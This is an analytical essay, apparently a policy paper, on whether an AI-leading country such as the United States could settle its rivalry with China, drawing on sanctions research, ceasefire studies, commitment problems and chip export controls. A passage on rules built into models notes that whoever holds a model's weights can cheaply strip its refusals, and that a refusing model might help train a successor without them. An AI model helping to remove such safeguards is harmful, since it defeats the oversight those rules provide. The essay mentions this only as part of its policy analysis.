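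Growth of 30% is far above most forecasts, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much. Using a growth model, RAND estimates that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth between 2025 and 2045. At 6.8% growth instead of 30%, a leader would need 30 years to pass half and 91 years to pass 90%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress, which they thought could raise growth a great deal. Their forecast implies that the 30% case is unlikely, but still likely enough that a rival government could not ignore it.

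### What the rival would concede

Suppose the rival starts with 17% of world output, roughly China's share. The last column below uses the earlier bargaining example, with a prize of 100 and costs of 5 for the leader and 10 for the rival. It assumes that each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output.

| Year | Leader's share of world output | Leader's output compared with the rival's | Least the rival would accept |
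|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1.5 times | 30 |
| 4.7 | 50% | 4.4 times | 8 |
| 7.8 | 67% | 9 times | 0 |
| 14.2 | 90% | 40 times | 0 |

On these assumptions, the rival would give up everything in dispute within eight years. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that wealth improves a country's odds of winning a war, which is doubtful when the rival has nuclear weapons. The rival's economy in the example grows by about half over the 14 years, so it can still afford every missile and submarine it had at the start. It can do as much damage in year 14 as in year 0 unless the leader spends its wealth on defences that work.

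The two Koreas are a real example of an even wider gap. The Bank of Korea estimates that the South's national income is about 60 times the North's. North Korea has not accepted the South's terms, and it built nuclear weapons while falling further behind. It may be an extreme case, because China has helped it and its rulers have been willing to let the population go hungry. Even so, it shows that a government can lose an economic contest completely and still refuse to give in to its rival.

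A rival might also act before the gap opens, because the least it would accept falls from 30 to nothing in eight years, and such a rapid decline can make an early war attractive. Forethought deliberately leaves out whether other countries would intervene by force. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks even a small nation with a big enough head start could outgrow everyone else, but only if the others neither attacked nor blockaded it.

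An economic lead is more useful for getting things that don't need the rival's consent. The leader can attract the rival's allies and trading partners, set technical standards and outbid the rival for raw materials. A Forethought essay argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by using it to claim most of the solar system's resources, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. The essay leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources, since other countries would see what was at stake.

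### Why an inventor's lead can leak away

The objection that Forethought finds most convincing is that countries can copy technology more easily than they can invent it. The growth example is very sensitive to this:

| How fast everyone else grows | Leader passes half after | Leader passes 90% after |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.7 years | 14 years |
| 10% a year | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| 20% a year | 14 years | 41 years |
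| 3% for two years, then 30% | Never (its share stops at 35%) | Never |

The estimated American lead over China in AI models is about seven months. If the others caught up after that long, the leader's share would stop rising before it reached 28%. A fixed delay matters more if growth keeps speeding up. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares this to cyclists on a downhill stretch, where the gap in time between them stays the same but the gap in distance grows.

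Stopping the copying would be hard even for a government that wanted to. American AI companies would have software that could design robots, but most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to build new machines in German factories, so the new industry would grow there. Washington could ban such sales, but American companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Forethought thinks a sustained effort to stop the copying would most likely come from an American-led bloc trying to exclude authoritarian countries, or from a small group that had seized power and could overrule everyone else.

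Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America having memorized the design of its machinery, and he soon helped build mills in Rhode Island. Britain kept getting richer between 1880 and 1913, but the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that its share of the world's manufacturing fell from about 23% to 14%, while the American share rose from 15% to 32%.

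Forethought cites Britain as an encouraging precedent because its share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The essay calculates that a similar rise would put the United States at about 70%. (The US share, at 25%, can't rise eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's could, from 1:3 to 8:3.) Britain's rise shows how far a new technology can lift one country, but its later decline shows how hard it is to keep others from using the same technology. Even at its height, Britain's lead did not make other great powers obey. The lead paid for a navy and allies, but Britain still needed more than twenty years of war to defeat France.

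The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that historians and governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology. Steam power, electricity and computers each raised a country's productivity only after spreading through many industries, which took decades and required large numbers of ordinary engineers who could adapt them. In Ding's account, Germany led in the chemical industry of the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across its factories. Japan later overtook American firms in memory chips and consumer electronics, yet the United States gained more from using computers throughout its economy.

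If AI follows this pattern, the country with the best models could lose the economic contest to one that uses slightly worse models everywhere. But AI may spread faster than earlier technologies, because a model can do much of the work engineers would do to adapt it. The same LessWrong commenter argues that spying and copying happen at a human pace, while AI research may not. A leader would escape Ding's pattern if its technology improved much faster than rivals could copy it, but so far rivals have copied the models within months.

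### The Soviet retreat

The Soviet Union is the best example of a great power that gave up a rivalry without losing a war to its rival and while it still had a huge nuclear arsenal. Between 1987 and 1990 it agreed to destroy its intermediate-range missiles, left Afghanistan, let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall and accepted a united Germany in NATO.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that economic pressure explains much more of the Cold War's end than scholars had thought. Soviet growth had slowed while the military and the empire took a large share of output. Western companies were also spreading production and research across borders, so a country outside those networks fell behind in technology. Brooks and Wohlforth see the new foreign policy ideas that became influential in Moscow in the 1980s as largely a response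 to these pressures rather than a separate cause.

The timing of the first cutbacks supports the view that economic decline drove the Soviet retreat. Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* presents evidence that the retreat began before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Earlier leaders had capped the growth of military spending, and in 1980–81 they privately gave up the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which Moscow claimed the right to keep its allies communist by force. Wohlforth sees the same reluctance to pay for force in how they handled the Polish crisis of those years. He argues that standard realist theories would predict that a declining Soviet Union would appease the stronger superpower.

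English argues in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that this account neglects the "new thinkers" who wanted a different relationship with the West. The objection is strongest on how far the Soviet Union retreated. Economic decline gave any Soviet leader a reason to cut spending, but a hardliner could have cut aid to distant allies and still kept troops in East Germany. The men who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991 faced the same economy and wanted a different policy. Decline probably made some retreat likely, while Gorbachev and his advisers made it rapid and mostly peaceful.

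The size of the lead alone doesn't explain the outcome. Western estimates at the time often put Soviet output at about half of America's, a far smaller gap than the one between the Koreas. The contest also lasted more than four decades, and American leaders could not have known that someone like Gorbachev would come to power.

Germany has stayed united since 1990, and Russia has not tried to reverse that. But after its economy recovered in the 2000s, Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of the country in 2022. An exhausted state can stop competing without accepting the result, and a later government with more money may try again.

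### Sanctions

A leader that didn't want to wait for its rival to tire could cut off the rival's trade and finance. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) studies sanctions episodes from 1914 to 2000 and gives each two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. It counts a product of 9 or more as a success, so a modest contribution to a partly achieved goal is enough.

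| Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|
| All cases | 34% |
| Modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner | 51% |
| Weakening an adversary's military potential | 31% |
| Other major policy changes | 30% |
| Target is a democracy | 47% |
| Target is an autocracy | 28% |
| Relations were cordial beforehand | 46% |
| Relations were antagonistic beforehand | 19% |

An American demand that China give up competing in AI would fall into the least promising categories. Only nine of the antagonistic cases succeeded, and seven of those also involved military force or the threat of it.

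Robert Pape, whose work on bombing also found punishment ineffective, thinks even these figures are far too high. The study's previous edition counted 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape (1997) reviewed those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* and accepted five. He attributed 18 of the others to force, including foreign-backed coups. He found no meaningful concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes or otherwise not sanctions, and considered three unclear. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original researchers, disputed his findings, and Pape defended them in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

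The two counts differ mainly because Hufbauer and colleagues credit sanctions that helped, even when military force was also used, while Pape counts only what sanctions achieved by themselves. Pape's test better fits the question of whether a rivalry can be settled without war. It is also strict, because he generally credits a military threat when a concession followed soon after it, even if sanctions had been hurting the target for years.

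Both counts also miss many threatened sanctions that worked without being imposed. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) reports that the success rate rises above 50% when explicit threats are included. In *Economic Sanctions*, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) review a database of 1,547 cases since 1950. They suspect that large countries once got their way by threatening small ones, and that this became harder as trade gave the small ones other partners.

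A much bigger economy does not seem to make sanctions more likely to succeed. In the data of Hufbauer and colleagues, the median sanctioning state had an economy about 105 times the size of its target's, and it made little difference whether the ratio was 10 or 200. In the growth example, the leader would need more than 18 years to reach the median ratio. It would then have the same advantage as a typical sanctioning state, whose sanctions usually fail.

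The size of the target's loss matters more. Successful sanctions cost the target 3.3% of national income on average, compared with 1.6% for failed ones. Costs of that size are hard to impose on a country that can trade elsewhere. After Western buyers turned away from Russian oil, China and India together took close to 75% of Russia's crude exports in early 2023, up from 26% in 2021, according to a study that Felbermayr and colleagues quote. The Kiel Institute's *Effectiveness of sanctions* finds that sanctions on trade worth 1% of a country's GDP lower it by only 0.3 percentage points on average over five years, and that serious damage begins when sanctions cover trade worth about 10% of GDP.

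Sanctions might work better for a state that produced 90% of world output than they have in the past, because it would be much harder to replace than any state that has imposed them so far. But it would probably have reached that position by limiting trade with its rival to stop the rival from copying its technology. By then the rival would have learned to live without it and would have little trade left to lose. A leader that wants to use sanctions later therefore has to keep trading in the meantime, even though this makes its technology harder to protect.

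### Chip controls

American limits on selling advanced AI chips to China are closer to what Pape calls a strategic embargo than to sanctions. A strategic embargo denies an adversary particular goods to delay its military progress. It can succeed even if the adversary concedes nothing, because its purpose is to keep the lead rather than to change the other government's mind.

The chip limits would be a poor way to change Beijing's mind in any case. Iacoviello notes that few people expect Washington to lift them soon, whatever China does. If Beijing expects the same, it has no reason to comply and a strong reason to build its own chips. To use the limits for bargaining, Washington would have to say which Chinese actions would end them, and be willing to give up part of its lead when China complied.

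Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues in detail that the controls are preserving the lead. It cites an analysis that puts the Chinese company Huawei's output of computing power at only 4% of the American chipmaker Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at Chinese AI labs say a shortage of chips is a main constraint. The paper says these labs have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centres and training on the outputs of American models. Prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The paper argues that if Washington and its allies closed these routes, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

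Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs, and it would benefit if they had fewer chips and could not learn from its models. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in Ding's ChinAI newsletter, likens the company's confidence to religious dogma and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence. The production figures and the Chinese executives' complaints are good evidence that the controls hurt. The claim about a longer lead is weaker, because the controls began in 2022 and Chinese models were still only months behind in 2026. Evasion may explain this, as Anthropic says, but skilled researchers may also have found ways to do more with less. Cutting off Chinese labs' access to foreign data centres, which the controls did not cover when the paper came out, would be a better test.

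Denial can also provoke the war it is meant to make unnecessary. In the summer of 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off its oil exports to Japan, which had supplied most of the country's oil. Japan's leaders could have withdrawn from China and Indochina to get the oil back, but they chose to attack in December, before their reserves ran down. Chips are needed less urgently than oil because an army can fight for years without new ones. A nuclear-armed China would also have far more to lose from a war than Japan thought it did. But a government that believed AI would decide its future might view losing access to chips much as Japan's leaders viewed losing access to oil.

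### Buying the rival's agreement

A leader that grows very rich can also pay its rival to stop competing. Amodei proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies first secure a lead in AI by controlling the supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would then share the benefits of AI with countries that support its strategy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they would do better to give up the rivalry in exchange for the benefits.

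The economic part of the offer could be very attractive. Suppose the rival in the growth example could grow by 15% a year with the leader's technology instead of 3% without it. After ten years its economy would be four times its starting size instead of 1.3 times. Refusing would therefore cost it two-thirds of the income it could have had by then, a far larger loss than sanctions have usually caused.

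Sharing would also reduce the leader's advantage. After those ten years the leader would be five times the rival's size if it shared, and fifteen times if it didn't. The leader could try to share only what adds little to military power, such as new medicines, or to provide AI as a service that it could switch off. But a rival that relied on that service would want guarantees that it would continue.

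*Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* identifies a political difficulty. It describes the benefits as a sweetener to stop autocracies from competing, after which the democracies would use the same technology against them. Amodei says openly in his essay that he hopes AI will help democracy spread. China's leaders can read that, and they would have to decide whether to accept a deal that made their country richer but might remove them from power. Beijing could more easily accept a deal that only required it to stop competing in certain areas and left its system of government alone, but that would give the coalition less of what Amodei wants.

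Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, rejects the plan for a different reason. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls it fundamentally flawed and bad for American security, chiefly because nobody knows how to control the systems the coalition would be racing to build. If he is right, the coalition might have no benefits to offer.

By 2026 Anthropic's published strategy put less emphasis on a bargain with Beijing. The paper's three recommendations are to tighten the chip controls, protect American models from copying and promote exports of American AI. The inducements are therefore mostly for other countries, which would buy American technology from companies including Anthropic. In the paper's favourable scenario, a large lead gives Washington "significant leverage" to encourage Chinese cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, but the paper doesn't specify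 what China would receive in return. Anthropic also rejects the idea that the race has a finish line and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage", so the rivalry continues even in its best case, with the United States in a stronger position to negotiate.

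## What could make a settlement last?

A leader may get its rival to sign an agreement by fighting, threatening or paying, but the agreement still has to last. Political scientists have mostly studied this by asking why some wars start again after a ceasefire.

### Monitors, buffer zones and terms

In *Interstate Peacekeeping*, Fortna (2004) examined 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1997, counting each pair of enemies separately. The same two states went back to war in 21 cases.

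After allowing for differences in how fragile the peace was, Fortna found that unarmed international monitors cut the risk of another war by about 85% and armed peacekeepers by about 90%. If a ceasefire had a 10% chance of failing each year without monitors, an 85% cut would lower its chance of failing within ten years from 65% to 14%. The adjustment matters because peacekeepers tend to go where peace is most fragile. They deployed far more often after a draw than after a clear victory, and never after the three wars in which the winner eliminated the losing state or replaced its government. Without the adjustment, peacekeepers seem to make things worse, since war returned after over half of the 34 ceasefires where they served, compared with about a fifth of the others.

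In Fortna's account, a ceasefire holds because each side expects the other to hit back if it cheats. Monitors can't stop an army, and larger missions did no better than small ones, but monitors do make a surprise attack harder to prepare. They investigate who started a clash, so an aggressor can't easily pose as the victim. They also let a government answer a minor violation with a complaint, when it might otherwise have to shoot back or look weak.

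AI could help monitor a ceasefire. South Korea wants to use uncrewed and AI-based systems to watch its demilitarised zone, and RAND has studied remote sensing for a ceasefire in Ukraine. A policy brief from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, GCSP (2026), warns that such systems could add to tension if governments introduce them carelessly. Governments already detect most violations themselves, but they often lack a neutral witness whom other countries will believe, and sensors that belong to one side can't provide that.

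There are two reasons to be cautious about this data. The Arab-Israeli wars account for 19 of the 48 ceasefires. Also, a government that plans to attack is less likely to admit monitors, so some of the apparent benefit of monitors may come from governments that would have kept the peace anyway.

Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) finds that demilitarised zones, outside guarantees and joint commissions for settling disputes, when written into an agreement, also affect how long peace lasts. Fortna's *Peace Time* adds that states usually put the most effort into such measures when peace is hardest to keep. But *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) extended Fortna's data back to 1914 and found that the strength of an agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted. The longer period includes the peace after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army,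 sent in inspectors and demilitarised the Rhineland, but nobody forced German troops out when they entered it in 1936.

Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, argue that even strong agreements can fail if either side thinks another war would bring it better terms, because monitors and penalties will often be too weak to hold it back. Ceasefires lasted longer when the battles had consistently favoured one side, so that both could see what the terms should be. They failed significantly more often when outsiders had pressed the parties to stop fighting.

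Whether a ceasefire lasts seems to depend partly on the kind of outside pressure behind it. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (Pechenkina, 2020) compared similar ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 with and without such pressure. Diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure made no difference in the long run, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. A great power that uses only diplomatic pressure may therefore get a truce without changing what either side expects from fighting.

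Terms that were right at the signing can also become wrong. In Fortna's data, later changes in the two sides' relative power went with renewed war. The earlier bargaining example, with a prize of 100 and war costs of 5 for the stronger side and 10 for the weaker, shows how much change a deal can absorb. Suppose the two sides agree on 90 for the stronger side:

- If its chance of winning rises above 95%, the stronger side would gain by attacking.
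- If its chance of winning falls below 80%, the weaker side would gain by attacking.

The deal is safe only while the odds stay within that 15-point band, which is again as wide as the two sides' costs combined. If AI cuts the stronger side's cost to 1, the upper limit falls to 91%, so a deal that was fair when signed could fail after the leader's position improves very slightly. Consistent victories by an army with better AI might make the right terms obvious, but only while its lead stays roughly the same size.

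### Replacing the loser's government

A winner can try to avoid this problem by installing a government that doesn't want to fight. Lo and colleagues found that peace lasted longer after wars that ended this way. The effect faded with time if the winner installed a puppet, but not if it installed a democracy. Reiter, writing for E-International Relations, considers imposed regime change more reliable than peacekeepers for keeping the peace, and cites Germany, Italy and Japan after 1945.

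Downes and O'Rourke (2018), in *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran*, studied all the successful overt regime changes of the previous 200 years and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In the ten years after one country overthrew another's government, the two were just as likely to fight each other as pairs of countries without a regime change. They were more likely to fight if the intervener had installed a dictator. Downes and O'Rourke explain that an imposed leader has to please both the foreign patron and the people at home, who usually want different things. A leader who obeys the patron risks a revolt, and one who doesn't risks another intervention.

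Downes and O'Rourke's original article, *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2016), drew replies in the same journal from Ruolin Su (*Reconsidering the Outcomes of Foreign-Imposed Regime Change*, 2017) and Michael Poznansky (*Friends, Foes, and Foreign-Imposed Regime Change*, 2017).

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lo and colleagues compare imposed regime change with other ways of ending a war. Enemies often fight again after those other endings. Downes and O'Rourke include regime changes that happened without a war, and their comparison group includes countries that were never enemies. Regime change could therefore be better than leaving a defeated enemy in power and still fail to produce a friendly neighbour.

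Counting only wars between states also makes regime change look better than it is. By that measure, the United States was at peace with Afghanistan's government for most of the twenty years in which American soldiers were fighting the Taliban. Few cases since 1945 support the optimistic finding. Only three of Fortna's 48 ceasefires followed a conquest or an imposed government, and one of those was North Vietnam's absorption of the South, which left no second state to attack. In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes advises governments to save regime change for exceptional cases, and a rival with nuclear weapons is very unlikely to be one.

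### Promises that nobody could enforce

Most measures that help ceasefires last depend on the victim being able to retaliate or outsiders being able to punish the aggressor. In civil wars, where one side often has to disarm, outsiders have been crucial. Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* found that between 1940 and 1990, peace talks always succeeded if a third party agreed to enforce the treaty and usually failed if none did. The contrast is striking, though outsiders may have offered guarantees mainly where a deal was already likely.

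No third party could enforce a treaty against a state with a decisive strategic advantage, so that state would have to bind itself. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this. Under their proposal, which they call restraint, the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if its AI made this easy. It could still compete with them in other ways. The aim is to protect the United States from a preventive attack.

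The power-shift problem is that a promise made now has to bind a much stronger country later. A president could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, but American voters might not punish a later president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments usually punish a promise-breaker by refusing to deal with it, but a country that dominated them might not care. Patell and Guest think such a country would still have some reason to keep its promises, since ruling by fear could be less attractive than outgrowing everyone else, but they doubt that this would be enough.

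The type-shift problem is that a government's aims can change, as Libya's case illustrated. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival keeps the peace only if the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive is no higher than the rival's loss from a preventive war divided by its loss from being dominated. If the rival would lose 50 from war and 250 from domination, it can tolerate a 20% risk. If every change of government in Washington had a one in ten chance of bringing aggressive leaders to power, the risk would be 19% after two changes and 27% after three. The rival might therefore attack even if it completely trusted the current president, because it could not be sure of later ones.

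### Why paying in advance proves nothing

A leader could try to prove its good intentions by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest use the political scientist Kai Quek's division of such costs into four kinds:

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Does keeping the promise spare the leader the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a base to defend an ally |
| Instalment | Later | No | Maintaining the base |
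| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Yes | A public pledge that would embarrass whoever broke it |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the leader gets it back | A deposit that a third party holds |

Sunk costs work well for some messages, but they fail here because an aggressive government has more to gain from being believed than a restrained one. Suppose a preventive war by the rival would cost the leader 50, and dominating the rival later would be worth 200 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If the rival will attack unless the leader makes some expensive gesture, a restrained government will spend up to 50 on it. An aggressive government will spend up to 250, because peace also preserves its chance to gain 200, so it will be willing to make any gesture that a restrained government would.

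Instalment costs fail for the same reason. The leader has to bear them whatever it does later, so they don't make domination any less attractive once it becomes possible.

### Deposits

A deposit that the leader would lose by attacking can remove its reason to attack. If the leader hands 200 or more to a third party, an aggressive government would gain 200 from attacking but lose at least as much. The rival then doesn't need to know which kind of government it faces. The exception is an aggressive government that fears leaving its advantage unused more than it fears a war now. It might refuse to make the deposit, but refusing would reveal that it is aggressive.

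A smaller deposit could be enough if the rival isn't sure that the leader is aggressive. Suppose the rival can tolerate a 20% risk of domination. It sees a 20% chance that the leader would gain 100 from domination, a 20% chance that the leader would gain 200, and a 60% chance that the leader is restrained. Without a deposit, the risk is 40%. A deposit of 100 would deter a leader who would gain only 100, reducing the risk to 20%.

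Patell and Guest identify three practical difficulties with this kind of escrow:

- If the leader gets the deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack.
- AI might make the leader so rich that a painful deposit becomes trivial.
- A state able to dominate its rival might also be able to seize the deposit.

A promising proposal for making a settlement last is for the United States to keep a large number of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control. It could use them remotely, so it would never need to ask for them back. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To prevent this, the United States would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking the rival alone.

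The deposit would have to include chips that the United States still needed after its attack. If it had already used them to design the weapons it wanted, losing them would hurt much less. The host would have to be willing to defy a country that had just defeated a great power, and trustworthy enough not to withhold the chips for leverage in an unrelated trade dispute. The host might also try to steal the models running on the chips.

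The deposit may not have to last forever. Patell and Guest point out that a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does. The American lead over China in AI models was about seven months in 2026. Unless that lead grew a great deal, a deposit that held for a few years could cover much of the dangerous period.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a nearly automatic penalty. If a participant complained of a serious violation, United Nations sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. But the procedure could only punish Iran. When the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran could do little except stop complying too. A settlement with a country that leads in AI would need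 to penalise the stronger side automatically, even though that side is better able to refuse the penalty.

### Removing the option to attack

A foreclosure guarantee is a step that makes it impossible, or at least very difficult, for the leader to threaten its rival's survival. If the rival could be sure the step was permanent, the leader's future intentions would no longer matter, which would solve both the power-shift and type-shift problems.

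One version relies on weapons that work only in defence. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested in 1986 that advanced technology might make such weapons possible, and called them "active shields". A missile might be designed to fire only if its owner was under attack. Patell and Guest explain that this would be hard to build because the owner could feed the missile false evidence of an attack to unlock it, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep it locked. A missile that switches itself off when it enters the rival's airspace is more practical, because it only has to detect its own location. Such weapons would also have to make up most of the leader's arsenal, since a rival would gain little if only a few were restricted.

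The other version restricts the AI itself. The leader could build models that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing decisive weapons, or models that have them but refuse to use them to endanger another country's survival. A general ability to do research undermines the first approach, because a model that can design a better battery or sensor may also help design a better weapon. Both approaches also have to carry over to the next generation of models, and a model that refuses to attack might still help train a successor that doesn't refuse. The leader could try to train each model to help only with successors that follow the same rule. Patell and Guest warn that this would make mistakes in the rule very hard to correct, and that the same technique could lock in a malicious rule.

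### Who could check, and who could undo it

#### Rules in the models

AI developers publish documents, often called model specifications, that describe how their models should behave. A developer could add a rule that the model must respect other countries' sovereignty. A rival country could read the rule and test the public version of the model, but not the copy on a classified military network, which is the one it would worry about.

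The rule would also be unreliable and easy to reverse. Current training doesn't make models refuse consistently, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can cheaply remove its refusals. A defence ministry would have a legitimate reason to remove them, since a model that would never help violate another country's borders might refuse to plan a strike on an invader's airfields.

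Patell and Guest suggest protecting such rules with procedures, including a public process for changing the specification and audits whenever someone removes a safeguard. This would help a little, because to cheat, officials would have to break domestic rules as well as a promise to a foreign country. But the procedures still depend on officials reporting honestly on secret programmes.

#### Limits in the chips

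Hardware could enforce some limits more firmly. Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, mechanisms built into AI chips that would restrict the chips to permitted kinds of work. In 2025 the designers thought the technology might need several more years of development. Even then, it would be hard to define forbidden work narrowly enough to allow ordinary science.

To verify the limits, the rival would have to examine the chips' design, check that the factory had followed it, and confirm that military data centres used only those chips. The owner physically possesses the chips, so it could tamper with the mechanism. It could also make new chips without it. Neither side would easily trust a mechanism that the other had designed. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied having built any.

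#### Inspection

An inspector would have to confirm that the leader's declared AI systems are safe and that the leader has no others. Checking that the declared systems are safe requires access to some of the leader's most valuable secrets, which the rival could use to improve its own models. Checking for undeclared systems is easier, because it mainly means tracking chips across the country.

The host government can end inspections at any time by refusing entry, but the rival would notice at once, as the world did when North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002. Several months' warning would be useful if the leader still had to train a model or build weapons, but nearly useless if the forbidden system already existed in a hidden building.

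| Measure | What the rival could check | Who could undo it | Would the rival notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty rule in a model | The published text and the public model | The developer, or anyone with the weights | Probably not |
| Limits in chips | Design and samples, with the owner's permission | The owner, by tampering or using other chips | Perhaps, if inspectors track the chips |
| Inspection of data centres | Chips at declared sites | The host government | Yes at declared sites, no at hidden ones |
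| Chips held abroad | Their presence and number | The host, or the leader if it seized them | Yes |

#### Domestic law

Reversing a law is also slow and public. Congress could require its own consent before any attack designed to prevent retaliation, which would make it harder for one president to change course. Such a law would need careful wording. Patell and Guest note that one war-powers bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by machines could be over in an afternoon, so the bill might not have covered it. Congress did not pass that bill or two more recent ones. A rival would also remember that the United States bombed Iran in 2025 without asking Congress first.

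Showing restraint can also alarm the people it is meant to reassure. If the Pentagon suddenly wrote strict rules for weapons derived from advanced AI, Chinese leaders might reasonably suspect that it had just invented one.

### A hypothetical settlement between the United States and China

Suppose that by the early 2030s the United States is two years ahead of China in AI. The two governments nearly went to war over an act of sabotage and now want to settle the rivalry. Both still have nuclear weapons. The table lists terms they might need and rates how well tools that existed in 2026 could support them.

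| Term | Who needs it most | Existing tools | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| China keeps nuclear forces that can retaliate | China | Its own submarines and mobile missiles; satellites that can count new interceptors | Good, unless tracking improves suddenly |
| The United States doesn't try to overthrow China's government | China | Public pledges; Congress's war powers | Weak |
| China can buy advanced chips and AI services | China | Export licences | Weak, because Washington can revoke them |
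| Military AI won't help plan a disarming strike | China | Published rules for civilian models | None |
| China doesn't attack Taiwan, and Washington doesn't back its independence | Both | Satellites, nearby forces and public statements | Good for an invasion, poor for a cyberattack |
| Neither side steals or sabotages the other's AI | United States | Tracing of cyberattacks | Weak |
| Neither side secretly builds a far larger AI project | Both | Satellite images of data centres; records of chip sales | Partial |
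| The two sides investigate incidents together | Both | Military hotlines; joint commissions like those in earlier arms treaties | Good, if both take part |

The tools for upholding a settlement work best for terms about ships, missiles and buildings, and worst for terms about intentions or software. In 2015, for example, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would knowingly support cybertheft of commercial secrets, but within a few years American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Hotlines help only if the other side answers. In February 2023 China declined an American request for a call between defence ministers after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

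A settlement would therefore have to depend mainly on China's nuclear forces. As long as they could survive an attack, Beijing wouldn't need to believe every American promise, and Washington wouldn't need to accept the more exotic kinds of escrow. A limit on missile interceptors would help, because satellites can watch rockets and launch sites. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to such a limit in 1972, but the United States withdrew in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice. A longer notice period would give China more time to build extra missiles or send its submarines to sea if Washington decided to withdraw.

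China's access to chips is harder to protect. A later president could cancel an export licence, so Beijing would want chips in its own warehouses. Washington would worry that China would take the chips and then race to catch up. The two sides could trade in instalments, for example a few months' supply of chips for each completed round of inspections, so that neither would lose much if the other cheated. This would narrow the American lead, which is one of the concessions Washington would be making for the settlement.

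The inspections would probably start with the largest data centres, where satellite images and electricity use can be checked against what each government declares. They couldn't rule out a small hidden project or a better algorithm, so both sides would want the settlement to survive some cheating, and China's ability to retaliate would again matter more than the inspectors' reports.

The treaty would also need a process for changing its terms. If one side's AI kept improving faster, one government might be tempted in the third year to fight over a division that had suited both in the first. Regular talks could adjust the chip deliveries and the limits on interceptors in small steps before the gap in AI capability became dangerous. The side that was gaining would ask for more at every meeting, and the other would have to decide each time whether giving way was still better than a confrontation.
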